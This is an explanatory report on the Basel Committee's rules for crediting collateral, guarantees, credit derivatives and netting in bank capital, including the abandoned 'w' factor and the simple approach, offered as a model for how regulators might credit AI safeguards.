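# Basel eligibility rules and haircuts for credit-risk mitigation, and their use as a model for crediting AI safeguards

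## Bank capital, risk weights and what a mitigant can change

Credit risk is the risk that a borrower fails to repay. Banks reduce it by taking collateral, getting a guarantee from a third party, buying a credit derivative that pays out if the borrower defaults, or agreeing with a customer to set its deposits against its loans. Bankers call this credit risk mitigation and each instrument a mitigant. Every bank must fund part of its lending with its own capital, but regulators require less capital for a loan with good protection than for the same loan without it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central bankers and bank supervisors, sets the international rules on how much less. A mitigant counts only if it passes a set of eligibility tests. In many cases the bank must then reduce its value by a percentage, called a haircut, to allow for adverse price moves.

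Regulators of artificial intelligence face a similar question. Some rules sort AI models by training compute, the amount of calculation that went into building the model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a compute threshold. A regulator designates a model by placing it in a class that carries extra duties. Compute is only a rough guide to the harm a model could do, and a developer may argue that its safeguards have already reduced the risk. Safeguards are measures meant to stop the model from causing harm, such as misuse filters, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or restricted access. A regulator who accepts that argument in principle still has to decide which safeguards count, how much credit each one earns and when the credit lapses. Bank supervisors have worked on the same three questions for decades, with the advantage that most collateral has a market price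 and a price history, which safeguards lack.

### Why banks hold capital

Most of the money a bank lends comes from depositors and other creditors, who expect it back. The rest is capital, which is mainly money shareholders have paid in and profits the bank has kept, plus some long-term instruments that absorb losses before depositors do. The bank lends out its capital along with its other funding rather than holding it as cash. Capital is useful because losses fall on it first.

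According to Slaughter and May's *Basel III* (2022), a law firm's guide to the rules, capital lets a bank absorb ordinary losses and keep trading in bad times, protects depositors by making insolvency less likely, and lowers systemic risk. Systemic risk is the danger that one bank's failure brings down others that had lent to it, and it became a global concern when Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008. In the guide's example, a bank with leverage of 30 to 1 loses all its common equity if the value of its assets falls by 3.4%. Capital does not ensure that a bank has enough ready cash. Northern Rock in Britain got into trouble in the same crisis because it ran short, and separate liquidity rules now address that problem.

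Banks treat capital as their most expensive funding because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. They therefore have a reason to buy a mitigant that lowers their capital requirement, apart from the losses it prevents, and a reason to claim more capital relief for it than it deserves.

### Risk weights and the 8% minimum

If regulators asked for the same capital against every 100 of lending, a bank would hold as much against a loan to a sound government as against one to a struggling company. The Basel Committee's answer is to weight each loan by its riskiness before applying the minimum. An exposure is the amount the bank could lose if the counterparty, the party that owes it money, fails to pay. The risk weight is a percentage that reflects how risky the exposure is. Multiplying the two gives risk-weighted assets, and the bank needs capital of at least 8% of the total:

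Risk-weighted assets = exposure × risk weight

Required capital = 8% × risk-weighted assets

Banks can determine risk weights in two ways. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank uses its own rating systems, with its supervisor's explicit approval. Under the standardised approach, it reads the weights from tables in CRE20, the Basel Committee's chapter on individual exposures. The rules on mitigants that matter here belong to the standardised approach. Where national law allows the use of agencies' credit ratings, the main weights are as follows.

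| External rating | Governments | Banks | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA– | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| A+ to A– | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| BBB+ to BBB– | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| BB+ to BB– | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B+ to B– | 100% | 100% | 150% |
| Below B– | 150% | 150% | 150% |
| Unrated | 100% | 30% to 150% | 100% |

Unrated banks have a range of risk weights because the lending bank must grade them itself, largely on whether they meet their own regulators' requirements. A lender must also check that a borrower's rating is fair. If it finds more risk than the rating implies, it must move the exposure up at least one band, but it can never use the check to move the exposure down.

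A four-year loan of 100 to an unrated company has a risk weight of 100%, so risk-weighted assets are 100 and the bank needs 8 of capital. The same loan would need 4 of capital if the company were rated A, and 12 if it were rated below BB–. A loan to a weak company can therefore require less capital if the company has no rating. The loan's term doesn't affect this calculation, but it matters if protection expires before the loan does.

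The figure of 8 depends on three assumptions. First, the company belongs to a group with annual sales above €50 million, since smaller firms are treated separately. Second, neither the company nor its parent has securities listed on an exchange. This matters in countries that do not allow agencies' ratings in capital rules, such as the United States. There, the Committee permits a weight of 65% for a company that the bank judges to be "investment grade", but only if the company or its parent has listed securities. Third, the bank has made no specific provision against the loan, because CRE20 applies the weight to what remains after provisions.

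The 8% is a minimum, and actual requirements are higher. Slaughter and May point out that Basel III kept this ratio but added a capital conservation buffer and, in certain circumstances, a counter-cyclical buffer. Supervisors can also ask an individual bank for more. A separate leverage ratio compares capital with the bank's exposures without weighting them for risk. The 8% alone is enough to show how protection changes the requirement, because the buffers are also percentages of risk-weighted assets.

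### What a mitigant can change

Required capital is the exposure multiplied by the risk weight and by 8%. The 8% is the same for every loan, so a mitigant can reduce required capital only by lowering the risk weight or the exposure.

The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* chapter on credit risk mitigation, CRE22, covers four kinds of mitigant. Collateral is an asset, usually cash or securities, that the borrower or someone acting for it pledges to the bank, which may seize and sell it after a default. A guarantee is a third party's promise to pay if the borrower does not. A credit derivative is a contract in which a protection seller agrees, for a fee, to pay the bank if the borrower defaults or some other defined event occurs. A netting agreement lets the bank subtract what it owes a customer, typically a deposit, from what the customer owes it, so that only the difference is at risk.

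Guarantees and credit derivatives change the risk weight by substitution. The bank applies the guarantor's weight to the covered part of the loan and keeps the borrower's weight on the rest. Suppose a bank rated AA guarantees 60 of the 100. That 60 now carries a weight of 20% and contributes 12 to risk-weighted assets, while the other 40 still carries 100% and contributes 40. Total risk-weighted assets fall from 100 to 52, and required capital falls from 8 to 4.16. A guarantor whose own weight is 100% or more would bring no relief here.

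Collateral can work in the same way. Under the Committee's simple approach, the secured part of the loan takes the risk weight of the collateral, generally with a minimum of 20%. The comprehensive approach instead reduces the exposure by subtracting the collateral's value after haircuts from the loan. If securities are worth 60 after haircuts, the exposure drops to 40, still weighted at the borrower's 100%, and the requirement is 3.2. Netting uses the same arithmetic, with the loan as the exposure and the deposit as the collateral, so a deposit of 60 in the same currency and for at least the same term would also bring the requirement to 3.2.

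The 0.96 difference between 4.16 and 3.2 is the capital the bank holds in case the guarantor fails. Substitution replaces the borrower's risk with the guarantor's, so it treats the protection as certain only if the guarantor's risk weight is zero. Subtraction treats the covered part as safe, so whether the bank holds enough capital depends on whether the haircut was large enough.

Under the general rules, a mitigant can lower a loan's capital requirement or leave it unchanged, but it can never raise it. A bank also cannot count the same protection twice. If a bond's rating already reflects a guarantee, the bank cannot use that rating and also claim capital relief for the guarantee. If collateral and a guarantee each cover part of a loan, the bank must divide the loan into portions and calculate the capital requirement for each one separately.

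### Who makes the rules

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after serious disturbances in currency and banking markets. By 2022 its members came from 28 jurisdictions, and its secretariat is at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland. Its standards have no legal force until national legislators and regulators write them into their own rules. Governments have practical reasons to adopt them. According to Slaughter and May, adherence has become a mark of credibility among supervisors, and it can affect whether one country's regulator allows another country's bank to run a branch.

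The Committee's first Capital Accord, adopted in 1988, introduced risk weights and the minimum ratio, but the weights were crude. A bank could lend to a weaker company, charge it more interest and hold no more capital than it would for a strong one. Collateral and credit derivatives often did not reduce the capital requirement, so banks had little regulatory reason to use them. Basel II replaced the Accord and tied requirements more closely to risk by relying on agencies' ratings and banks' own models. It also added supervisory review of each bank and public disclosure as two further "pillars" alongside the minimum requirements.

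The financial crisis began before Basel II was due to take full effect on 1 January 2008. Banks had barely begun to apply the rules, so it would be unfair to blame the rules for the crisis, and Slaughter and May do not. But the crisis showed that banks held too little capital, that much of it failed to absorb losses, and that their market-risk models had systematically underestimated rare and severe events. The Committee responded with Basel III, which introduced a stricter definition of capital and new buffers in 2010, the leverage ratio in 2014, and revised approaches to credit risk in December 2017.

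CRE22 governs mitigants under the standardised approach. Its newest version takes effect on 1 November 2028, but most of it reflects the December 2017 revision, which has been part of the Basel Committee's framework since 1 January 2023. The Committee has added a technical amendment, published on 28 October 2025, on hedging counterparty credit risk, which is the risk that the other side of a derivative or securities-lending deal defaults.

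National adoption of Basel III is uneven. The EU has applied all of it except the market-risk rules since 1 January 2025, according to the European Commission's notice *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* (June 2026). Britain's final rules, in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), take effect on 1 January 2027, except those for market-risk models, which follow a year later. They differ from the Basel text in places, including the weights for unrated companies. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes the US proposals of 19 March 2026 as the second full attempt, after one in July 2023. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote to finalise the rules by the end of the year.

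### The order of work

When a bank claims capital relief on the loan of 100, it and its supervisor first check whether the mitigant is eligible. Eligibility is yes-or-no: if the bank cannot enforce a pledge in court, the pledge brings no relief, whatever the asset is worth. For eligible collateral, the bank then chooses the simple or the comprehensive approach. It must use the same one throughout its banking book (broadly, the loans and securities it holds rather than trades), so it cannot pick whichever gives more relief on each loan. Guarantees, credit derivatives and netting have their own methods.

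The officer then applies the haircuts the method requires and adjusts for currency and maturity mismatches. Protection in a different currency from the loan may lose value when exchange rates move, and protection that ends before the loan does leaves the bank exposed for the remaining years. The maturity adjustment comes after the haircuts because its formula uses the value left once they have been applied.

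Finally, someone has to check that the capital relief matches the actual reduction in risk, because a mitigant can also create new risks, such as a dispute over who owns the collateral or a market in which nobody will buy it. The Committee calls these residual risks. If a bank does not control them adequately, its supervisor may impose additional capital charges beyond what the formulas require.

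## Checking that protection is legally enforceable, controlled and independent of the borrower

Suppose the company that wants the loan of 100 pledges government bonds worth 60 after haircuts, and the bank hopes to cut its capital requirement from 8 to 3.2. The bank must first show that it could take and sell the bonds if the company failed, that it can manage them in the meantime, and that their value doesn't depend on the company's health. If any of these checks fails, the requirement stays at 8.

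A bank finds out whether a pledge works only when the borrower defaults, so a mistake in these checks may leave it with too little capital for years without anyone noticing.

### Legal enforceability

CRE22, the Basel Committee's chapter on mitigants, requires the documents for every kind of protection to bind all parties and be legally enforceable in all relevant jurisdictions. The bank must have done enough legal review to verify this, have a well-founded legal basis for its conclusion, and carry out further review as necessary to make sure the documents remain enforceable.

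One loan can involve several jurisdictions. The company may have its registered office in one country, the pledge may follow the law of a second, and the bonds may sit in a third with a custodian, a firm that holds securities for others. Courts in any of the three might have to decide who gets the bonds. The Basel Committee's *The New Basel Capital Accord* (2001), which first proposed these tests, required banks to obtain legal opinions for each jurisdiction and suggested updating them annually. The current text mentions neither formal opinions nor a review interval. A bank can therefore skip a routine opinion on law that hasn't changed, but its supervisor has to judge whether the bank's legal review was sufficient instead of checking the date of an opinion.

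For collateral, the bank must also have the right to sell the assets or take possession of them promptly if the counterparty or the custodian defaults or becomes insolvent. It must take every step that local law requires to obtain and keep an enforceable claim. Lawyers call this perfecting the claim, and it often means entering it in a public register, where other lenders can see it. An unregistered pledge may still bind the company that gave it, but in many legal systems the bank cannot enforce it against the company's other creditors in a bankruptcy, which is when the bank needs it.

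The bankruptcy of General Motors shows how a registered claim can be lost. In October 2008 the company was paying off a lease financing of about $300 million. Its lawyers drew up a list of public filings to cancel and mistakenly included the main filing behind a separate $1.5 billion loan. JPMorgan Chase was agent for the lenders on both deals. The bank and its lawyers reviewed the papers but missed the error, and the cancellation was registered. General Motors filed for bankruptcy in June 2009. In *Motors Liquidation* (2015), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the cancellation was effective because JPMorgan had authorised the filing, even though nobody had meant to give up the security. The duty to keep the legal review current matters because a review at the time of the loan would have found nothing wrong.

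Unsettled law is harder to deal with than a clerical error because the bank can't fix it. Suppose the company's home country passes an insolvency law that freezes creditors' claims for a year, and no court has yet decided whether the freeze applies to pledged securities. The bank's lawyers may expect to win, but CRE22 doesn't specify how confident they must be. A reasoned opinion supported by similar cases might count as a well-founded basis, but a bare prediction would not. If the freeze does apply, the pledge fails anyway, because the bank must wait a year and so can't sell promptly, even if nobody disputes its claim.

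In 2001 the Basel Committee limited credit for netting balance-sheet items to loans and deposits with a single counterparty. It did so partly because courts in many countries had not sufficiently tested agreements that net across different products, according to its supporting document on the standardised approach.

### Control of the collateral

A sound legal claim gives a bank little protection if the bank is too disorganised to use it. CRE22 requires banks to have clear and robust procedures for selling collateral on time, including any steps the law requires before they can declare a default. If the contract requires written notice and the bank sells without giving it, the borrower may be able to challenge the sale.

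Some agreements let each side make margin calls, which are demands for more collateral as prices move. These agreements are standard in derivatives traded directly between two parties and in deals that exchange securities for cash. Ordinary secured loans, like the loan of 100, generally lack them. CRE22 requires banks with margin agreements to devote enough resources to running them, as measured by how timely and accurate their own calls are and how fast they respond to calls from others. These banks also need policies to monitor and report the volatility and liquidity of the securities, any concentration in one type of collateral, the rights they give up over collateral they have posted, and the reuse of collateral. Reuse matters because a bank that has passed on a borrower's bonds to raise cash may have to find replacements at short notice.

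If a custodian keeps the company's bonds in the same account as its own and then fails, its creditors may claim the whole pool, and the bank may have to compete with them for bonds it thought were held separately. CRE22 therefore expects a bank to make a reasonable effort to have its custodian hold the collateral apart from anything the custodian owns. A bank that checked the account structure and got written confirmation might satisfy this requirement even if the custodian later failed to keep the assets separate. The separate requirement that the bank be able to seize the collateral in the custodian's insolvency is stricter, because it concerns the bank's actual legal rights rather than its efforts.

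A bank that uses any mitigant, not only collateral, must control the residual risks it creates. CRE22 only lists headings for these controls, such as valuation, systems and concentration, but the Basel Committee explained them in its 2001 supporting document. Credit officers should keep assessing the borrower's finances however good the collateral is. Staff should revalue marketable securities, preferably every day, and estimate how much of the loan would become unsecured in a stressed market, including the time and cost of a sale. Systems should track where each piece of collateral is. A bank might also cap the collateral it accepts from any one issuer. It should plan for roll-off risk, the risk that protection expires while the loan is still outstanding and the bank cannot buy more.

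A bank also takes on an exposure when it hands over collateral. A bank that borrows 100 in cash against bonds worth 105 stands to lose 5 if the lender fails and does not return the bonds. CRE22 therefore requires the banks on both sides of such a transaction to hold capital. A bank that lends out securities must hold capital against the risk that the borrower defaults and, if it still bears the securities' credit or market risk, against the securities themselves. A bank that acts as an agent, arranging a deal between a customer and a third party and guaranteeing that the third party will perform, must calculate its capital as if it had done the deal itself.

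### Protection that fails with the borrower

Enforceable collateral can still be worthless when the bank needs it. Under CRE22, the borrower's credit quality must not have a "material positive correlation" with the mitigant or its residual risks, which means the protection must not weaken when the borrower does. The Committee gives the example of securities issued by the borrower or any related entity, which are ineligible.

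Suppose the company pledged its own bonds instead of the government's, and they also had a market value of 60 after haircuts. The formula would again reduce the exposure to 40. But if the company defaulted and its bonds fell to 30% of that value, the bank would have collateral worth 18 against a loan of 100, having held capital as if only 40 were at risk. The haircut can't account for this because the Committee sets haircuts from ordinary price moves over a short period, not from prices after the borrower defaults.

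Material correlation is easiest to recognise when the collateral is a related security. It is harder to judge when a property developer pledges shares in a construction firm that depends on it for half its orders, or when a company buys a guarantee from an insurer that has sold the same protection to all its competitors. The failures of AIG and the bond insurers in the financial crisis were of this second kind. CRE22 sets no numerical threshold for a material correlation, so a bank has to argue such cases on their facts. The reference to residual risks widens the test further, to cases where the borrower has no connection with the issuer of the collateral but is so large a dealer in it that its default would leave nobody to buy the securities. The 2001 proposal covered only correlation between the borrower and the value of its collateral, whereas the current wording also covers guarantees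 and credit derivatives.

The rule disqualifies protection that is highly correlated with the borrower, but it gives no extra relief when the correlation is low. When a sound and unrelated bank guarantees a loan, the lender loses money only if both the borrower and the guarantor default, which is much less likely than either default alone. The Basel Committee could write a usable rule to exclude obviously dependent protection, but to reward this "double default" effect it needed a simple proxy for correlation, and it found none that balanced prudence with simplicity. It also thought that the available proxies could create perverse incentives. GlobalCapital's *Banks Fire Broadside At Basel Accord*, a trade-press report from 2001, describes bankers' complaints about the omission. One of those bankers, Andrea Fabbri of the Italian bank IntesaBci, accepted that no reliable model of joint default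 existed and asked only for the option to add one later. The current substitution method still gives no credit for the double default effect.

### Double counting, disclosure and the limit on the requirement

One general condition bars banks from counting the same protection twice. Suppose an agency rates the loan of 100, rather than the borrower, and gives it an A because of the pledged government bonds. The risk weight falls to 50% and the capital requirement to 4. Without the ban, the bank could also subtract the 60 of collateral, apply the 50% weight to the remaining 40 and hold only 1.6. Banks also cannot use principal-only ratings, which cover repayment of the sum borrowed but not the interest.

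A bank must also meet the Basel Committee's disclosure standard, DIS40, to get relief for any mitigant, however sound the individual pledge. In the 2001 version, the Committee wanted banks to publish their exposures before protection, the amounts that collateral and guarantees covered, and their risk-weighted assets with and without the effect of the mitigants. Investors could then see how far a bank's capital position depended on its protection, but not whether the pledges would be enforceable in court.

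Without the rule that protection never raises the capital requirement, a bank might turn down a weak guarantee that still had some value. However, the rule applies only to the calculated requirement. If a supervisor adds a charge for residual risks, a bank with careless collateral procedures could in principle have to hold more capital than if it had taken no collateral.

### The "w" factor

Once a pledge passes the eligibility tests, the formulas assume that it will work and allow only for changes in the collateral's price. In January 2001 the Committee proposed adding a charge for the possibility that the pledge would not work at all. This proposal comes closer than anything else in the history of these rules to the problem of an AI safeguard whose reliability nobody has established.

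The Basel Committee described two ways in which a bank could lose money on collateral. It might sell for less than expected, which the haircut covers. Or the bank might fail to establish its right to the collateral, or find it effectively worthless for some other reason, and so remain fully exposed to the borrower. The Committee pointed to Long-Term Capital Management, a US hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, as proof that even a fully collateralised position carries risk. It named the charge for this second kind of loss *w* and generally set it at 0.15. For a loan with collateral the formula was:

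Risk-weighted assets = r × the larger of [E − (1 − w) × C] and [w × E]

Here r is the borrower's risk weight, E is the exposure and C is the value of the collateral after haircuts. The first expression gives the bank credit for only 85% of that value. With 60 of government bonds against the loan of 100, the first expression is 100 − 0.85 × 60, or 49, and the requirement is 3.92 instead of 3.2. The second expression sets a minimum. If the bonds were worth 100, both expressions would give 15 and the requirement would be 1.2. It would still be 1.2 if the bonds were worth 200. For a borrower with a risk weight of 150%, the minimum would rise to 1.8. The Committee wanted the requirement to stay linked to the borrower so that banks would keep caring whom they lent to, even when they had enough collateral.

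Guarantees and credit derivatives had their own version. The covered part of the loan took a risk weight of w × r + (1 − w) × g, where g is the guarantor's weight. For the loan of 100, full protection would have had these effects:

| Protection covering the whole loan | w | Capital without w | Capital with w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities worth 100 after haircuts | 0.15 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Deposit of 100 under a netting agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
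| Guarantee from a bank rated AA | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Guarantee from an insurer rated AA | 0.15 | 1.60 | 2.56 |
| Credit derivative from a bank rated AA | 0.15 | 1.60 | 2.56 |

The Committee would also have set w at zero for certain repos, short-term deals in which one party sells government securities and agrees to buy them back. To qualify, both sides had to be cash or government securities with a zero risk weight. The parties had to revalue the securities and adjust the collateral daily unless the deal was overnight. They also had to use standard documents and a proven settlement system, and be able to sell the collateral within four business days of the last valuation before a missed margin call. The Committee used this market as its benchmark because the securities were easy to sell and the documents were well tested. So w depended on evidence, but it could take only two values. The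 Committee explained why the charge should be above zero for less tested arrangements, but it did not derive the figure of 0.15. It asked for comments on the right level for cash collateral.

Banks disliked almost everything about it. Hermann Watzinger of Merrill Lynch told GlobalCapital that the factor "was a killer" and that no one could believe it. One reason, shown in the bottom half of the table, was that the same bank's promise to cover the same loss required 1.6 of capital if the parties called it a guarantee and 2.56 if they called it a credit derivative. Fabbri warned that banks would rename their derivatives as guarantees.

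Conrad Bahlke, a New York lawyer, described the legal side of the dispute in GlobalCapital's *Credit Derivatives & Synthetic Securitizations Under The Basel Proposal*. The Committee had said that, for guarantees and credit derivatives, w was meant to reflect how far courts had upheld the documents in practice. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which represents derivatives dealers, called this a "legal charge" that ignored the industry's work on making its contracts enforceable. Bahlke also noted that w would not apply to banks using the advanced internal ratings-based approach, which could use their own assessments of how much risk a guarantee or derivative had transferred, within limits set by supervisors. The most sophisticated users of credit derivatives could therefore have avoided the charge, which would have fallen on banks with simpler methods.

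Banks successfully objected that the Committee was charging twice for one risk. They argued that haircuts and the new capital charge for operational risk already covered anything w might cover, according to *Basel scraps 'w' charge from pillar 1*, a report on the trade site Risk.net. ISDA added that losses on repos and credit derivatives had been minimal.

The argument about haircuts is weak. The proposed haircut on a long-dated AAA government bond was 4%, which allows for a fall in its price over a couple of weeks. It does not protect a bank that has lost its claim to the bond. There was some overlap for securities that are hard to sell, because the Committee had already been cautious about liquidity when it set the haircuts. The argument about operational risk is better, since the definition the Committee finally adopted for that charge includes legal risk. But the simplest version of the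 charge was a percentage of the bank's gross income, so it would not have risen when a bank replaced sound collateral with doubtful collateral. The small losses showed that the documents had worked so far, but credit derivatives were a young market in 2001 and few of the contracts had been through a severe downturn.

A better objection to w was that it was blunt. A bank that paid for thorough legal work on a corporate pledge faced the same 0.15 as a bank that did the minimum, so the charge gave neither a reason to improve. The charge also varied with a promise's legal form in ways that had little to do with how likely the promise was to fail.

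On 21 September 2001 the Basel Committee's Capital Group, which was responsible for this part of the rules, announced in *Update on work on the New Basel Capital Accord* (2001) that it had changed its mind. It repeated that the possible failure of protection raised serious concerns about whether banks had really reduced or transferred their credit risk. But it now thought supervisors should deal with the problem bank by bank, as they already did for interest-rate risk on ordinary lending, because this would keep the framework fairly simple and practical.

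CRE22 still contains no w. A supervisor can impose a charge instead, but the rules don't set its size. Whether the bank faces a charge, and how large it is, depends on how closely the supervisor has checked.

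## Accepting collateral and applying the simple approach

A sound pledge lowers the capital requirement only if the asset is also on the Basel Committee's list of eligible financial collateral, which consists of cash, gold and securities. A bank can accept other assets, such as a company's delivery vans or its customers' unpaid invoices, and these may well reduce the bank's losses after a default. But under the standardised approach, the bank must hold the same capital as if it had taken no collateral.

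### The list of eligible collateral

The tests for bonds depend on whether national law allows agencies' credit ratings in capital rules. The simple approach accepts the following:

| Collateral | Where ratings are allowed | Where ratings are not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Cash on deposit with the lending bank | Eligible | Eligible |
| Gold | Eligible | Eligible |
| Government bonds | BB– or better | Eligible if liquid |
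| Bank bonds | BBB– or better, and some unrated bonds | Grade A banks, if liquid |
| Company bonds | BBB– or better | "Investment grade" companies, if liquid |
| Securitisations | BBB– or better | Risk weight below 100%, if liquid |
| Short-term paper | A-3/P-3 or better | Same tests as the issuer's bonds |
| Shares and convertible bonds in a main index | Eligible | Eligible |
| Investment funds | Daily public price, and only assets on this list | Same |

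"If liquid" means the supervisor is "sufficiently confident" that the security trades in an adequate market. Securitisations are securities backed by a pool of loans. A-3 and P-3 are the lowest investment-grade ratings for short-term debt.

Cash has to be on deposit with the lending bank. If the company openly, unconditionally and irrevocably pledges a deposit at another bank, the lender applies that bank's risk weight to the covered part of the loan, since it would lose money if that bank failed. A lender can also get cash protection by selling investors credit-linked notes, which repay less if a named borrower defaults. The Committee treats qualifying notes as cash collateral because the lender already has the investors' money.

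The rating threshold for governments is three notches lower than for other issuers, which helps banks in countries with weaker ratings, where government bonds may be the main collateral available. An unrated bank bond is eligible only if it is senior debt listed on a recognised exchange and every rated issue of the same seniority from that bank is rated at least BBB– or A-3/P-3. The lender must also have no information suggesting that the bond deserves a lower rating, and the supervisor must be satisfied that the bond is liquid.

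In countries that do not allow ratings, the lender grades the issuer itself. A bank qualifies for Grade A if it can meet its commitments whatever the state of the economy and satisfies its regulator's published capital requirements and buffers. If the bank doesn't make those requirements available, the lender must put it in Grade B or lower, and its bonds do not count as collateral. The "investment grade" test for companies relies more on the lender's judgement, although the lender has a stake in the result. Government bonds have to pass only the liquidity test, with no credit threshold. A heavily indebted government's bonds could therefore be eligible, but under the simple approach they would usually bring no capital relief, because their own risk weight would be too high. Supervisors can base that weight on export credit agencies' country risk scores, in which case it ranges from 0% for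 the safest governments to 150% for the riskiest.

The comprehensive approach accepts everything in the table, plus shares and convertible bonds that are outside a main index but listed on a recognised exchange, and funds that hold them. It can accept these more volatile assets because it applies a haircut to each one. Neither approach accepts resecuritisations (securities backed by other securitisations), even those rated AAA.

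### What a closed list gains and loses

A bank officer can check most of this list in minutes. Nearly all the assets have a public price, and two banks in the same country will usually reach the same answer about the same bond. Supervisors have limited time to examine each case, and with this list they don't have to assess a bank's argument that its particular collateral is better than it looks.

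One drawback of the list is its sharp cutoff. A company bond downgraded from BBB– to BB+ becomes ineligible overnight, although the chance of default has risen only a little. In a recession, agencies downgrade many companies at once, so banks can lose capital relief just when capital is hardest to raise. The other drawback is that assets off the list provide no capital relief, however good they are. CRE20, the chapter on risk weights, gives a 100% weight to a loan that finances a ship or an aircraft and has no rating of its own, even when the bank could seize and sell the ship or aircraft.

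This affects small firms most, because they seldom own bonds. Castellano and Dubovec (2018), two legal scholars, point out in *Credit Creation* that small and medium-sized companies borrow mainly against movable property, such as equipment, inventory and invoices, and that the Basel rules strictly limit recognition of such collateral. Many countries have reformed their laws so that lenders can register and enforce claims on movable property more easily. The reformers assumed that a good legal claim reduces credit risk whoever the lender is. The capital rules don't recognise that reduction, and according to Castellano and Dubovec the mismatch encourages lending to move outside the banking system.

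Their legal argument is stronger than their argument about price. A bank can use a modern register to confirm that it has first claim on a printing press, but the register doesn't show what a used press will sell for when several printers have failed in the same year. A regulator could reasonably welcome the legal reforms and still refuse capital relief for the press.

Under the foundation version of the internal ratings-based approach, the bank estimates how likely the borrower is to default but takes most other inputs from the rules. This version accepts all the financial collateral described above. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach* chapter, CRE32, adds receivables (money owed to the borrower), commercial and residential property, and other physical collateral. Each of these added types must meet a set of conditions instead of appearing on a list of named assets.

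For physical collateral such as machinery or vehicles, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires the bank to show its supervisor that it could sell the assets quickly in a liquid market, that they have well-established public prices, and that it receives close to those prices when it sells. The bank must have first claim, apart from certain debts that the law ranks higher, such as taxes. It must physically inspect stock and equipment when it revalues them. Receivables must fall due within a year and cannot be owed by the borrower's affiliates, and the bank should be able to sell them after a default without the customers' consent. Property must be valued at least once a year, and the borrower must be able to repay from something other than the income the property produces.

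Suppose the company pledges invoices worth 80 against the loan of 100. Under the foundation approach, the bank first takes 40% off their value, leaving 48. It then assumes that if the company defaulted, it would lose 20% of the 48 covered by the invoices and 40% of the other 52. The average loss is 30.4% of the loan, compared with 40% for an unsecured loan. Required capital in this approach is proportional to that loss rate, so it falls by 24%. Under the standardised approach, the same invoices would not reduce required capital.

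Conditions of this kind can admit assets that the rule-writers did not foresee. They also require much more from the supervisor, who has to decide whether a market is liquid and whether past sales support the bank's claim, so two supervisors might disagree about the same fleet of lorries. The Committee limits this flexibility to banks whose rating systems a supervisor has already examined and approved.

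Property is a partial exception to the closed list in the standardised approach. It isn't financial collateral there either, but CRE20 puts loans secured on property in a separate class, with risk weights that depend on the loan-to-value ratio. For a qualifying loan on commercial property that the borrower will repay mainly from rents, the weight is 70% if the ratio is at most 60%, 90% if it is above 60% but at most 80%, and 110% if it is above 80%.

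### How the simple approach works

Once the bank has accepted the collateral, the simple approach gives the secured part of the loan the collateral's risk weight. The reasoning is that if the borrower defaults, the bank will be left holding the collateral, and will then depend on whoever issued it. The rest of the loan keeps the borrower's weight:

Risk-weighted assets = C × c + (E − C) × r

Here E is the exposure, C is the market value of the collateral (up to the amount of the loan), c is the collateral's risk weight and r is the borrower's. In most cases c is at least 20%, even if the collateral's own weight is zero.

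Suppose the company pledges bonds worth 80 that were issued by an unrelated AA-rated company and have a risk weight of 20%. The secured 80 adds 80 × 20%, or 16, to risk-weighted assets, and the unsecured 20 adds 20 × 100%, or 20. Risk-weighted assets fall from 100 to 36, and required capital falls from 8 to 2.88.

The company must pledge the bonds for at least the four-year life of the loan. A pledge that ended a month early would get no credit, whereas the comprehensive approach can give partial credit for protection that ends before the loan does. The bank must also revalue the bonds at market prices at least every six months. If their value has fallen to 70 at the next valuation, risk-weighted assets rise to 70 × 20% + 30 × 100%, or 44, and the capital requirement rises to 3.52.

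The method makes no separate allowance for price falls between valuations. It also gives the same weight to a one-year bond and a 30-year bond from the same issuer. But when market yields rise from 4% to 5%, a 30-year bond with a 4% coupon loses about 15% of its value and a one-year bond about 1%. If the company's 80 of collateral were in 30-year bonds, such a rise would reduce it to about 68. The bank might then hold capital for up to six months as if only 20 were unsecured, when the actual figure was 32.

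The 20% floor covers part of this risk. The Basel Committee also cites the floor as its reason for making no adjustment when the collateral and the loan are in different currencies. The floor therefore has to allow for price moves, exchange rates and anything else that might go wrong, and it is the same for a short-dated government bond in the loan's currency as for a long-dated one in another currency.

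### Exemptions from the 20% floor

The first exemption is for cash on deposit with the lending bank in the same currency as the loan. The secured part then has a weight of zero. A deposit of 80 would reduce the risk-weighted assets for the company's loan to 20 and the capital requirement to 1.6.

A bank can also apply a 0% weight to government or public-body bonds that themselves qualify for 0%, provided they are in the loan's currency and the bank first takes 20% off their market value. If 80 of these bonds back the loan of 100, the exemption makes no difference. With the floor, the risk-weighted amount is 80 × 20% + 20 × 100% = 36. With the exemption, the bonds cover 64 of the loan at 0%, and the remaining 36 is weighted at 100%, which also gives 36.

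The two results match only because the borrower's weight is 100%. If the borrower had an A rating and a weight of 50%, the floor would give 80 × 20% + 20 × 50%, or 26, while the exemption would give 36 × 50%, or 18. Under the floor, the secured part adds 16 whatever the borrower's weight. The exemption's discount leaves a fifth of the bonds' value unrecognised, and the bank applies the borrower's weight to that fifth, so the secured part adds less for a safer borrower and more for a riskier one. At a weight of 150%, the floor gives 46 and the exemption 54, so the bank would not use the exemption, which is optional.

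The two methods also treat extra collateral differently. Under the floor, a fully secured loan of 100 has risk-weighted assets of at least 20, even if the company pledges bonds worth 200. Under the exemption, bonds worth 125 count as 100 after the discount, so the requirement falls to zero. The abandoned *w* charge would also have discounted collateral, but unlike the exemption, it had a minimum that extra collateral could not remove.

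The last exemption gives repos a weight of 10% if they meet conditions similar to those that would have exempted them from the *w* charge. Both sides of the repo must also be in the same currency, and after any default the bank must be able to end the deal and seize the collateral immediately. The weight falls to zero if the other party is a "core market participant". National supervisors decide who counts as one, and can include governments, central banks, banks, securities firms, some insurers, regulated pension funds and clearing houses. An ordinary four-year company loan cannot use this exemption.

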